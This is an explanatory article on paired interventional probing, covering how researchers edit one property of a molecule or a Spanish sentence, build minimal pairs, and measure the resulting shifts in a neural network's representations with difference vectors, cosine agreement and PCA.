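# Paired interventional probing: editing one property of an input and measuring how a model's representation changes

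## Representations, probes and correlated properties

Paired interventional probing is a method for testing whether a neural network's internal representation of an input tracks a particular property. A researcher edits the input so that, ideally, only that property changes, then runs both versions through the network and compares the internal numbers it produces for each. Researchers have applied the method to sentences, where the property might be the gender of a noun, and to molecules, where it is usually the presence of a small group of atoms.

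Suppose a network turns each molecule into a list of numbers, and those numbers can be used to predict accurately whether the molecule contains an amide (a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen and single-bonded to nitrogen). The network might be responding to the amide itself or to something that usually comes with amides, and paired interventional probing is meant to determine which.

The second possibility can arise with real datasets. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee, 2026) reports how often various groups of atoms occur in different collections of molecules. In its sample from PCQM4Mv2, a public set of about 3.7 million molecules for predicting an electronic property, roughly 14% contain an amide and 65% contain an aromatic ring, a flat ring such as benzene. In a set for predicting how readily compounds dissolve in fat, the figures are about 51% and 99%. If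 the two sets were mixed, a network that registered only which set a molecule resembled would still allow better-than-chance guesses about whether the molecule contains an amide.

### From a molecule to a vector

Each layer of a neural network takes the numbers from the previous layer and computes new ones. The representation of an input is the vector of numbers that a chosen layer computes for it. If x is the input and f is the network's computation through that layer, the representation is z = f(x). In ChemBERTa-2, a small model of molecules, z has 384 numbers. Information about a property may be spread over many of these numbers, so researchers usually study the whole vector.

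The properties probed in molecular work are mostly functional groups. A functional group is a small set of bonded atoms that gives a molecule characteristic behaviour, largely regardless of the rest of the molecule. Examples include the amide group and the nitro group (a nitrogen bonded to two oxygens). Functional groups suit probing because RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, can detect dozens of them automatically, so nobody has to label molecules by hand.

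A graph network treats the molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each atom starts with a short vector of basic facts, such as its element and whether it sits in a ring. In each layer, the network updates an atom's vector using the vectors of the atoms bonded to it, which is called message passing. After one layer, the vector carries information about the atom's immediate neighbours, and each further layer extends this range by one bond. Graph transformers instead let each atom's vector take in information from every other atom in a single step.

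This produces one vector per atom, while most probing needs one per molecule. The simplest solution is to average the atom vectors. Another is to add a virtual node, an artificial atom connected to all the real ones, and use its vector. *Probing Graph Representations* (Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski, 2023) compared the two methods on two common kinds of graph network, GCN and GIN. Functional groups were easier to predict from the average in GCN, but slightly easier to predict from the virtual node in GIN.

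A chemical language model instead works on text, usually SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a string of characters. Letters stand for atoms, `=` marks a double bond, `#` marks a triple bond, and single bonds are unmarked. Parentheses enclose side branches, and digits mark where rings close. Acetamide, a small molecule with an amide group, can be written as `CC(=O)N` or `NC(C)=O`, because the string depends on the starting atom and the path taken through the molecule. Software can canonicalise SMILES, which means fixing the path so that each molecule gets exactly one string.

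The model cuts the string into tokens (an atom, or a frequent run of characters) and computes a vector for every token at every layer. Some models are trained to fill in masked tokens, others to predict the next one. To get a single vector per molecule, Karnysheva and colleagues took the vector of a special marker that stands for the whole string, whereas Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, averaged the vectors of all the tokens.

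### Linear probes and how researchers use them now

A probe is a much simpler model that predicts a property from z while the network stays frozen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, w·z + b, and predicts "amide" if the result is above zero. Training finds good values for w and b. The probe places a flat boundary in the space of representations, and it scores well if most molecules with an amide fall on one side and most of the others fall on the other. A probe trained on ordinary, unedited inputs is a correlational probe. Its score measures how closely the property and the representation are correlated in that data.

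The weights w also define a direction in that space. Researchers often compare directions, usually by cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

The July 2026 study by Karnysheva and colleagues is a good example of current correlational probing. They probed eight pre-trained chemical language models for 78 substructures, from amides and phenols to a dozen kinds of ring, and compared them with six models that had random weights. They drew three random samples from PCQM4Mv2, each with 100,000 molecules for training the probes and 20,000 for testing, and dropped any substructure that appeared fewer than 200 times. They trained a separate linear probe for every substructure at every layer. Because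 many substructures are rare, they balanced each training set by discarding molecules from the larger class, which left about 19,700 of the 100,000 molecules for amides.

Rarity also affects the choice of score. About 14% of the test molecules contain an amide, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right 86% of the time. Karnysheva and colleagues therefore used the macro-averaged F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged molecules that have the group) with recall (the share of molecules with the group that the probe flags). The macro average calculates F1 separately for molecules with and without the group, then averages the two scores equally. A probe that always answered "no" would score about 0.46.

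Pre-training mostly made substructures easier to extract, especially in the upper layers. Amides, ketones, carboxylic acids and phenols became much easier to extract in all eight models, while three small rings (furan, thiophene and thiazole) became harder to extract in every model. When the researchers trained the models further to predict solubility in fat, the substructures that chemists consider relevant to it changed more than the rest.

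Better probe scores did not reliably mean better predictions, though. Extra training on molecules with furan, thiazole or thiophene raised the probe scores for those rings, but MoLFormer's error in predicting fat solubility rose from 0.565 to about 0.595. A small ChemBERTa-2 model improved or stayed level after the same training. Balaji and colleagues found a similar result when they enlarged their models from 0.5 million to 1 billion parameters. The variation in physical and chemical descriptors explained by linear probes rose from 74% to 94%, but the models' success at designing molecules with desired properties barely improved beyond 5 million parameters.

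The results for rings need the most care, because probes detected rings well from the first layer on, even in models with random weights. Karnysheva and colleagues suspect that the notation explains this. Canonical SMILES writes the atoms of aromatic rings in lowercase, so a probe for aromatic rings may need little more than information about lowercase letters. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, offer a condition that covers such cases. Something that a linear probe can extract from z counts as learned only if no linear function of the raw input can extract it too.

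Aromatic rings come close to failing that condition in graph data as well. Akhondzadeh and colleagues added up the input features of each molecule's atoms, without using a network, and trained a linear probe on the sum. It reached an AUC of 97.2 for aromatic rings, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The trained networks scored between 96.1 and 100. The input features already record whether an atom is part of a ring, so a network can add little.

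### Why a high score is ambiguous

Even when a property is not easy to read from the raw input, the probe, rather than the network, may have learned to compute it. A representation that preserves the whole input contains enough information to determine any property of that input, and a flexible probe with enough training examples can learn to compute it. The accuracy then reflects the probe's abilities more than the network's.

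Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to check whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorising words. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using representations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed across all sentences. Nothing in the language connects a word with its random label, so a probe can do well on this task only by memorising the words, and its accuracy on the real task may also come from memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a difference of 4.5 points. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity. Linear probes are the safer choice on this evidence, although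 scoring 71.2% on random labels still takes a lot of memorising.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solver is a lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the same paper pointed to the opposite ranking.

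For the amide question, a more important limit is that a control task cannot show whether a probe detects amides or the features that usually accompany them. Its labels are random, so they do not preserve the correlation between amides and those features. A probe can therefore be highly selective and still rely on a correlated property.

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found signs that probes for Spanish grammatical gender rely on correlated properties. Correlational probes predicted gender from the representation of a whole sentence with more than 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell to around 60%, close to chance, when the researchers added copies of the sentences in which they had switched the gender of a noun and its agreeing articles and adjectives. The probes may have been guessing gender from the topic. For example, a sentence about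 giving birth to six babies normally has a feminine subject, but in the edited copy a man gives birth, so that guess is wrong. Such sentences are odd, which may also account for some of the drop.

### The paired edit

Paired interventional probing compares a network's representations of two inputs that differ by one edit. For example, a researcher removes an amide from a molecule x and fills the open bonds with hydrogen to produce x'. If nothing else has changed, this is a minimal edit, and x and x' are an edited pair. The network computes representations z and z', and the difference vector v = z − z' gives the size and direction of the change. An aromatic ring that both molecules share cannot produce this difference by itself. If the difference vectors from many such pairs mostly point the same way, as measured by cosine similarity, the representation has a consistent direction associated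 with the edit. It is harder to tell whether that direction reflects the amide alone, because x' is also smaller than x.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues introduced the molecular version in 2023 and called it "pairwise probing". They drew on the study by Amini and colleagues, who called their own approach "naturalistic causal probing". Neither label is standard. Cai, Zhu and colleagues had already used "pairwise probe" in *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) for a different technique, which involves no editing. They checked whether matching phrases in a text, such as a pronoun and the name it refers to, have more similar representations than phrases that do not match. "Causal probing" can also mean altering the representation directly and observing how the network's output changes, as in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026). "Paired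 interventional probing" is a more literal description, because the researcher intervenes on the input and compares representations within each pair.

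## How a minimally edited pair is made

A minimal edit should change one property of an input and nothing else. Research on counterfactual explanations, in which a language model edits a text until its own prediction changes, offers a way to write this down. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define the ideal edit as the closest text that gets a different prediction. With a property p in place of the prediction, the definition becomes

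x' = argmin d(x, x'), subject to p(x') ≠ p(x)

x' is the nearest input, by some distance d, that has a different value of the property. The hard part is choosing d. For molecules, the obvious unit is the atom. For text, it could be the character, the word or the meaning. Researchers often use the distance between two embeddings, which are vectors that a separate network computes for whole sentences, as a proxy for difference in meaning. Kalyvas and colleagues thought no single distance was enough for text, so they used two. One was based on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The other was the cosine similarity between embeddings from MPNet, a language model.

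These measures can disagree badly. Adding "never" to "the programmer wrote the code" changes one word and reverses the claim, while "Sam gave the children presents" and "Sam gave presents to the children" differ in word order but describe the same event. In chemistry, replacing the nitrogen of acetamide with an oxygen changes only one heavy atom (any atom other than hydrogen) but turns an amide into a carboxylic acid. The SMILES strings `CC(=O)N` and `NC(C)=O` both represent acetamide, yet they differ at five of their seven positions.

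Linguists use a stricter definition for pairs that test grammar. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) defines a minimal pair as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that carry the same message and differ by one error. "The moon emerges" and "the moon emerge" are a minimal pair, but "the moon emerges" and "a moons emerge" are not, because the second sentence contains more than one error. Published pairs can fall well short of this definition. One English collection pairs a sentence about apples that "fell just a short fall to the lower deck" with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues discarded the quarter of pairs with the largest edit distances, then graded the rest by embedding distance. In other datasets, they found that the probabilities language models gave to the two sentences of a pair were strongly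 correlated, and that the correlation generally weakened as embedding distance grew, which is some evidence that embedding distance tracks how well a pair matches.

Embeddings are an awkward way to measure the size of an edit in probing, because an embedding is itself a representation. If it encodes gender only weakly, a gender edit will look tiny. Using the network under test would be worse, since the experiment is meant to measure how much that network's representation changes.

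### Deleting a group from a molecule

Akhondzadeh and colleagues define their edits by atoms and bonds. Their procedure has four steps, which nitrobenzene (a benzene ring with a nitro group attached) illustrates well:

1. Select molecules that contain the functional group. Nitrobenzene, `O=[N+]([O-])c1ccccc1`, is one.
2. Delete the atoms of the group. This leaves one carbon in the ring with an open bond.
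3. Fill the open bond with hydrogen. The result is benzene, `c1ccccc1`.
4. Check that the result is a valid molecule, in which every atom has a permissible number of bonds.

The procedure works best when the molecule has one copy of the group, attached to the rest by one bond. If a molecule has two nitro groups, deleting one does not change the property "contains a nitro group", so both must be deleted, which doubles the size of the edit. Amides cause a different problem because they often sit in the middle of a molecule. In paracetamol, the amide joins a methyl group to a ring, so deleting it and adding hydrogens leaves two separate molecules, methane and phenol. Both pass a validity check, but the result differs from paracetamol by more than the missing amide. A researcher can discard such cases, keep the larger piece, or join the pieces with a generated fragment, though the resulting molecule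 may be unlike those in the network's training data.

The validity check is fairly weak. It catches a carbon with five bonds, but it doesn't test whether anyone could make the molecule or whether the training data contained anything like it.

### Matched pairs and replacements

Medicinal chemists have for years used similar pairs, called matched molecular pairs, in which two compounds differ by a small structural change at one site. They usually look for these pairs in existing data because they want to know how the change affects a measured quantity such as potency, which requires both compounds to have been made and tested. Probing needs no laboratory measurement, so it can use molecules that exist only on a computer.

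Naveja and Vogt (2021), in *Automatic Identification of Analogue Series from Large Compound Data Sets*, trace most current search methods to an algorithm that Hussain and Rea introduced in 2010. It works as follows:

1. For each molecule, list the single bonds that lie outside rings and join two heavy atoms.
2. Cut one, two or three of these bonds at a time. Each cut separates a core from a removable part.
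3. Store the core in an index, written as canonical SMILES, together with the part that came off.
4. Look up which molecules share a core. Any two of them form a matched pair.

For example, the algorithm files nitrobenzene and benzoic acid under "benzene ring with one open site", the first with a nitro group and the second with a carboxylic acid group. It cuts up each molecule separately, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the database, rather than with its square as it would if every molecule were compared with every other.

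Cutting bonds alone will not find the pair of nitrobenzene and benzene, the kind of pair that deleting a group produces. Benzene has no bond outside its ring between two heavy atoms, so there is nothing to cut. Naveja and Vogt explain that finding such pairs takes an extra step, which caps each core with hydrogen and searches the database for the resulting molecule. The algorithm also misses changes inside a ring. Pyridine has a nitrogen at one position in the ring where benzene has a carbon, and no cut outside the ring can isolate that difference.

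The limit on the size of the change is a convention that varies between papers. Nitrobenzene and benzoic acid, for example, each have nine heavy atoms, three of them in the part that differs. *Systematic identification of target set-dependent activity cliffs* requires the shared core to be at least twice the size of the exchanged parts, which this pair just satisfies. The pair also passes the rule in *Chemical rules for optimization of chemical mutagenicity via matched molecular pairs analysis*, which allows changed fragments of 2 to 15 heavy atoms that make up no more than half the molecule. *Coder as Editor* (2025), which draws molecular edits from matched pairs, allows a replacement at the end of a molecule to involve at most 30% of its heavy atoms, so the pair fails at 33%. *Navigating the Chemical Space of ENR Inhibitors* allows at most ten differing heavy atoms and also requires an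 overall similarity score above 0.56.

Matched pairs are useful for probing because both members are real compounds. But chemists chose which compounds to make, so recorded pairs for a given group may exist only in the kinds of molecule where somebody expected the swap to be useful. Deletion can supply a partner for most molecules that contain the group.

Another way to make a matched pair is to replace the group instead of deleting it. Deleting the nitro group from nitrobenzene lowers the molecular weight from 123 to 78, while replacing it with a carboxylic acid gives benzoic acid, which has a weight of 122 and the same number of heavy atoms. But the difference vector then combines the effects of removing the nitro group and adding the acid, and a single pair cannot separate them. An isopropyl group (three carbons in a fork) would match the nitro group's heavy atoms in number and arrangement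 without adding an acid, but it is much less polar. Since every replacement adds properties of its own, it would make sense to replace the same group with several different ones. Whatever the resulting difference vectors share is more likely to come from removing the original group.

### Re-inflecting a sentence

The sentence procedure of Amini and colleagues starts with two collections of ordinary written Spanish that include a parse tree for every sentence. The tree links each word to the word it depends on. In *El programador talentoso escribió el código* ("the talented programmer wrote the code"), *el* and *talentoso* depend on *programador*, and *programador* depends on the verb *escribió* as its subject. The second *el* depends on *código*.

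To change the gender, the algorithm does the following:

1. It walks down the tree until it reaches a noun for a living being, using a lexical database to check, and makes a copy of the sentence. This noun is the focus noun.
2. It switches the focus noun to the other gender, so *programador* becomes *programadora*.
3. It visits the words that depend on the noun and re-inflects articles and adjectives to agree. *El* becomes *la*, and *talentoso* becomes *talentosa*.
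4. It continues down the branch in case further adjectives hang from those adjectives, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone.

The result is *La programadora talentosa escribió el código*. The algorithm leaves *el código* unchanged because its article belongs to another noun in the tree. A simple search-and-replace would have produced the incorrect *la código*. When the edit changes number, the algorithm also changes the verb if the focus noun is its subject, giving *Los programadores talentosos escribieron el código*. It also handles contractions, changing *al programador* ("to the programmer") to *a la programadora*.

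The gender edit changes three words. Changing only the noun would alter fewer words, but *el programadora talentoso* is ungrammatical, and the network might respond to the error. Amini and colleagues in effect count grammatical choices instead of words, and this edit changes only one, the noun's gender, which determines the forms of its article and adjective. They leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, even if its meaning fits the new gender poorly.

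A native speaker judged 100 randomly chosen edited sentences and found 73% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 82%. The figures were 76% for gender and 70% for number, but with only 50 sentences of each, the gap is too small to say that number is harder. Amini and colleagues consider the error rate acceptable for complex natural sentences, though it means that roughly one pair in four contains a faulty edited sentence. Random faults should mostly add noise to the average difference, but they could bias it if the algorithm fails on the same construction every time.

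The speaker judged whether the sentences were grammatical, but a grammatical edit can still change the meaning. In *El programador dijo que estaba cansado* ("the programmer said he was tired"), the adjective *cansado* does not depend on *programador* in the dependency tree, so a procedure that follows only the noun's dependents would leave it masculine. The result, *La programadora dijo que estaba cansado*, is grammatical but suggests that the programmer was talking about a man.

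### Templates and model-written rewrites

Templates avoid most of these mistakes. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap and fills it with each of two words in turn that differ in the property, so the researcher knows exactly which word changed. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses pairs such as "When Sam was at the park" and "When Sarah was at the park", which lead a model to expect "he" or "she". The names may still differ in more than gender, such as in how often they occur, and "Sam" can also be a woman's name.

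A larger worry is that templates cover a narrow range of sentences. Amini and colleagues compared their natural sentences with 2,740 pairs translated from two English template sets. Translation software often gave professions their stereotypical gender regardless of context, so the team inserted "handsome" or "pretty" before the English noun and dropped the sentences that were still mistranslated. The average difference in representation across these pairs pointed in a noticeably different direction from the average across the natural pairs.

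Templates do not guarantee good pairs either. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) examined 348 pairs from BLiMP, a set of English grammar tests made from templates. About 20 people had judged each pair. In 19 of the pairs (5.5%), at most half of the judges preferred the sentence the designers considered correct. One such pair was "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". The share was 6.6% in a similar set for Quebec French.

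Many researchers now use language models to rewrite natural sentences without hand-written rules. A good specification for an edit has several parts, as in *VoirDire* (2026), where each specification gives the attribute and the stretch of text to change, the rule for changing it, and conditions the result must meet, such as limits on word overlap and length. In one prompt, the model must shorten a review but keep every fact, number, name and claim.

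Clear instructions do not always prevent side effects. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) uses a prompt that tells a model to turn first-person sentences into sentences about a named woman while preserving the gender and identity of everyone else. In the prompt's example, the speaker deserves pay from a boss "because I keep her house clean". The rewrite has Eve deserving pay "because she keeps her house clean", so the house, which was clearly the boss's, could now be Eve's.

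Asking for smaller edits may mean that fewer of them work. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would change. On a dataset about income, an average of 97% of the edits succeeded when the models could change any amount of the text, but only 36% did when the researchers asked for minimal edits. More capable models were not clearly better in that study, but Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models did better on film reviews and on sentence pairs that test logical entailment. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size, and the edits mostly stayed close to the original text. The two studies used different tasks and data, which may explain the disagreement. Both tasks are also harder than making pairs for probing, because a model has to predict how an edit will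 affect its own answer, while a researcher can check a property such as the gender of a noun directly.

One way to detect unwanted changes is to ask for a second rewrite that undoes the first. *RATE* (2024) did this with texts scored by a reward model, a network that rates responses. The scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting must have altered something besides the intended attribute.

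Language models can also grade the edits. For *RewardExplainer* (2026), two models scored rewrites from 1 (failed or heavily altered) to 10 (a high-quality minimal edit), but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had written the rewrites and so was grading its own work. Tang and Qu's results are another reason for caution. When three recent models had to choose the better sentence in each BLiMP pair, they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, while a single human judge caught 47%. These figures are rough because there were only 19 such pairs. Tang and Qu have firmer evidence that the errors are systematic. Among pairs that people had accepted, ten open language models scored 18.9 points lower on those that a Gemini 3.8 Flash filter rejected than on those it kept. Filtering edited pairs this way could also remove the ones that networks handle worst. A human check of even a modest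 sample, like the one for Spanish, seems well worth the effort.

People and language models may also share an assumption about what should stay fixed. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that both tend to change as little text as possible, so model-written edits match human ones well on short, simple texts. *LIBERTy* instead compares model-written edits with texts generated from a known causal process, where changing one attribute can also change whatever depends on it, and finds that the edits do poorly by that standard. The right standard depends on the question. A researcher should hold the rest of the text fixed to learn what a network does with gender alone, but let the consequences follow to learn how the text would have read had its subject been a woman. The Spanish algorithm is a compromise that updates grammatical agreement but leaves out any further consequences for meaning.

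### Properties that no edit can isolate

For some properties the definition at the start of this section has no good solution. *Puente* ("bridge") is masculine in standard modern Spanish, and so is nearly every use of it that a network will have seen. An edit cannot make the noun feminine and leave it the same noun. In causal inference this is a violation of positivity, the condition that every value of the property must be possible in every context under study:

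P(G = g | L = ℓ, Z = z) > 0 for each gender g

Here G is the gender of the noun, L is its lemma (its dictionary entry) and Z is the rest of the sentence. When L is *puente*, the probability that G is feminine is zero. Substituting the feminine noun *pasarela* ("footbridge") would change the lemma as well as the gender.

Amini and colleagues therefore edit the gender of animate nouns only, which leaves them much less data for gender than for number. The training and development portions of their data contain 1,770 nouns for gender and 34,428 for number. *Madre* ("mother") and *padre* ("father") are separate words, so the researchers treat them as two forms of a hypothetical lemma that means "parent". This is reasonable, but it shows that whether an edit counts as minimal depends partly on which words the researcher treats as forms of the same lemma. A researcher could also invent a lemma for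 "crossing" and treat *puente* and *pasarela* as its masculine and feminine forms.

Functional groups can violate positivity too. The structures that Akhondzadeh and colleagues probe include benzene and aniline, which is a benzene ring with an amino group attached. An edit can remove the amino group and keep the ring, but any edit that removes the ring also removes the aniline.

Molecular weight is harder still to edit alone, because it is the sum of the atoms' weights and changing it means changing atoms. Replacing a hydrogen with chlorine adds about 34 units and one heavy atom, while replacing it with a propyl group (a chain of three carbons) adds about 42 units and three heavy atoms. Using both kinds of edit helps to separate weight from the number of atoms, but each still changes the structure. The closest to an exception is replacing hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier isotope, which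 adds about one unit without altering any bond. But if a graph network's input records only each atom's element, that input stays the same, and a SMILES model receives the unusual symbol `[2H]`.

Some grammatical constructions also lack a close partner, as *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) observes. One is the comparative correlative, as in "The more papers we write, the more fun we have". The paraphrase "When we write more papers, we have more fun" keeps most of the meaning but changes the structure of the whole sentence. Researchers who studied this construction made artificial partners by reordering the words, and also searched existing text for sentences that looked similar but were not comparative correlatives. Reordering keeps the vocabulary but loses the meaning. Sentences from existing text read naturally but may share little with the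 original beyond their surface pattern.

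## Measuring how the representation moves

In the difference vector of an edited pair, v = z − z', the length ‖v‖ measures how far the representation moved, and the direction shows which of its numbers rose or fell together. A single pair is weak evidence, because the edit may have had an effect peculiar to that molecule or sentence. Researchers therefore make many pairs and summarise them. For N pairs, the main summaries are:

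- the average difference, v̄ = (1/N) Σ vᵢ
- the mean pairwise cosine, which is the mean of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all i and j that differ
- the mean cosine with the average, (1/N) Σ cos(vᵢ, v̄)

Both cosines measure directional agreement, meaning how nearly parallel the difference vectors are. Under some assumptions about how the data were generated, v̄ also estimates the average causal effect of the property on the representation.

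The order of subtraction has to be consistent. Amini and colleagues always subtract the feminine version from the masculine one, even when the feminine sentence was the original. If they had always subtracted the edited sentence from the original, the vectors from feminine originals would have pointed the other way and cancelled some of the others.

### A worked example

Suppose a network's representation has only two numbers, and a researcher deletes a nitro group from three molecules.

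| Pair | Difference vector | Length | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 2.06 | 0.97 |
| 2 | (1.5, −0.5) | 1.58 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The first coordinates add up to 6 and the second coordinates to 0, so the average difference is (2, 0). For pairs 1 and 2, the cosine is

(2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5)) / (2.06 × 1.58) = 2.75 / 3.26 ≈ 0.84

The cosine is 0.97 for pairs 1 and 3, and 0.95 for pairs 2 and 3. The mean pairwise cosine is about 0.92, and the mean cosine with the average vector is about 0.97.

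The mean cosine with the average is higher than the mean pairwise cosine because averaging cancels some of the scatter. With many vectors of similar length, it is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise cosine, so a cosine of 0.5 with the average corresponds to a pairwise cosine of only about 0.25. Small samples widen the gap, since each vector is part of the average it is compared with. For example, ten vectors of equal length at right angles to each other have a mean pairwise cosine of 0 but a mean cosine of 0.32 with their average. Reporting only the cosine with the average can therefore make weak agreement look stronger than it is.

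The average difference v̄ depends on the lengths of the individual differences, while their cosines do not. If a molecule's representation is the mean of its atom vectors, deleting three atoms will usually change it more in a molecule of nine atoms than in one of thirty. Small molecules then influence v̄ more than large ones, so the lengths are worth reporting as well as the cosines.

The scale of each coordinate also affects the mean pairwise cosine. If the second number in the example were ten times as large, the difference vectors would be (2, 5), (1.5, −5) and (2.5, 0), and the mean cosine would fall from 0.92 to −0.04. The first number would still drop in every pair when the nitro group was removed. Agreement can therefore be low even when the edit has a regular effect on part of the representation. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating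 hyperplanes* (2020) uses a method that allows for this, because it assumes only that a flat boundary can separate one set of words from the other, not that the differences between related words are parallel.

### From word analogies to a gender direction

Comparing difference vectors comes from research on word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) took the vector for "Madrid", subtracted "Spain" and added "France". The result was closer to "Paris" than to any other word. This means Madrid − Spain is close to Paris − France, so the step from country to capital is about the same for both pairs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues cite this work as the inspiration for checking whether their molecular difference vectors line up.

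The analogy test is a poor way to measure this. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain that the standard version excludes the three input words as answers. Without that rule, the nearest word is usually the one the difference was added to, "France" in this example. "Paris" can also win simply because its vector is close to that of "France", whatever the direction of Madrid − Spain. When Fournier and colleagues compared the difference vectors directly, for 40 relations with up to 50 word pairs each, the cosines within a relation were generally positive but small.

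In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used differences between word vectors to find a direction for gender. They used several word pairs because individual words have quirks. "Grandfather", for instance, is also a verb, as in "to grandfather a regulation", but "grandmother" is not. The pairs also carry different stereotypes, and word counts from any finite body of text are noisy. The researchers note that, for these reasons, the differences are not parallel in practice.

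They tested ten word pairs by checking whether words that people considered gendered by definition, such as "waitress", were closer to the female or the male word in each pair. This classified 75% of the words correctly with "Mary" and "John", and 93% with "herself" and "himself". They then ran a principal component analysis on the differences between the two vectors in each pair, and one direction accounted for most of the variance. Ten random vectors had no such direction.

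A word embedding has one vector for "she" and one for "he", so the pair gives only one difference vector. In a network that takes context into account, replacing "she" with "he" produces a new difference vector in every sentence, so a researcher can collect thousands of them for a single property.

The measured change also depends on the position at which the researcher reads the vector. Amini and colleagues calculated average differences separately for nouns, for the adjectives that agree with them, and for the determiners that agree with them (words such as *el* and *la*). In BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, the average gender difference for nouns had a cosine of 0.86 with that for adjectives but only 0.58 with that for determiners. For number, the figures were 0.88 and 0.59. Researchers who describe a network's "gender direction" should therefore specify which words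 it covers.

### How much agreement is a lot

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. In d dimensions, their cosines typically have a magnitude of around 1/√d, or about 0.05 for ChemBERTa-2's 384 dimensions. A mean pairwise cosine of 0.2 over hundreds of pairs is far above that level. But comparison with random directions is a weak test, because almost any systematic effect of an edit would pass it.

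Fournier and colleagues use a harder comparison. They keep the countries in place, shuffle the capitals so that no country has its own, and recalculate the cosines. The shuffled differences can still be fairly parallel, because country names occupy one region of the space and capital cities another. The difference from France to Beijing then points in roughly the same direction as the difference from China to Paris. High agreement among the true pairs may therefore reflect only the separation between the two regions.

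The pairing consistency score measures how well cosines separate true pairs from shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means the two sets are indistinguishable, and 1 means they do not overlap. Several popular word embeddings scored above the baseline, so the regularities were real even though the analogy test was flawed.

Shuffling is also informative for edited inputs, but the results must be interpreted differently. It doesn't change the average difference v̄, which equals the mean of all the originals minus the mean of all the edited versions, however they are paired. It does change the agreement, because a true pair shares most of its structure, which cancels in the subtraction, while a shuffled pair leaves in all the differences between two unrelated molecules. True pairs should therefore agree much more than shuffled ones for almost any property. If shuffled pairs also agree strongly, the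 edit has a large effect compared with the ordinary variation between molecules.

Difference vectors can also be nearly parallel because the edit changes the input in almost the same way each time. Deleting a nitro group always removes one nitrogen and two oxygens, so even a simple sum of the atoms' input features, with no network, would change by almost the same vector in every pair. Only small details, such as the hydrogen count of the neighbouring carbon, would vary. A researcher who wants to attribute the agreement to training should run the same pairs through an untrained copy of the network.

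Researchers have recently used directional agreement to study how reliably steering vectors work in language models. A steering vector is an average difference between representations, usually of inputs that do and do not show some behaviour. Researchers add it to the model's representation as the model generates text. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality with the open model Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual difference vectors had a higher mean cosine with the steering vector.

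*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors from several kinds of prompt all shifted the model towards the intended answers on average, but pushed 29% to 43% of individual samples the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. The average alone would not have revealed this, because every set of pairs has an average difference, however scattered the individual differences are.

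Amini and colleagues tested more directly whether the average difference describes individual sentences. They masked a word, took its representation in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and added or subtracted the average difference to imitate an edit. They then compared the model's predictions for the masked word with those it made after a real edit. For determiners, the adjustment reduced the gap between the two sets of predictions from 4.85 to 0.67 on their scale. For nouns, adjusting for gender reduced it from 3.75 to 1.53. The average difference therefore captures much of the change in a typical sentence, but not all of it.

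### Principal components of centred pairs

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another way to look for a shared direction. It finds the direction in which a set of points varies the most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together. Each component's eigenvalue is the variance along it, and dividing that by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the component's share of the variance.

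Applied directly to the representations, PCA would mostly find the ways in which molecules differ from one another, such as their size or number of rings. Akhondzadeh and colleagues remove this variation with midpoint centring:

1. For each pair, calculate the midpoint m = (z + z')/2.
2. Subtract it from both representations.
3. Run PCA on the resulting 2N points.

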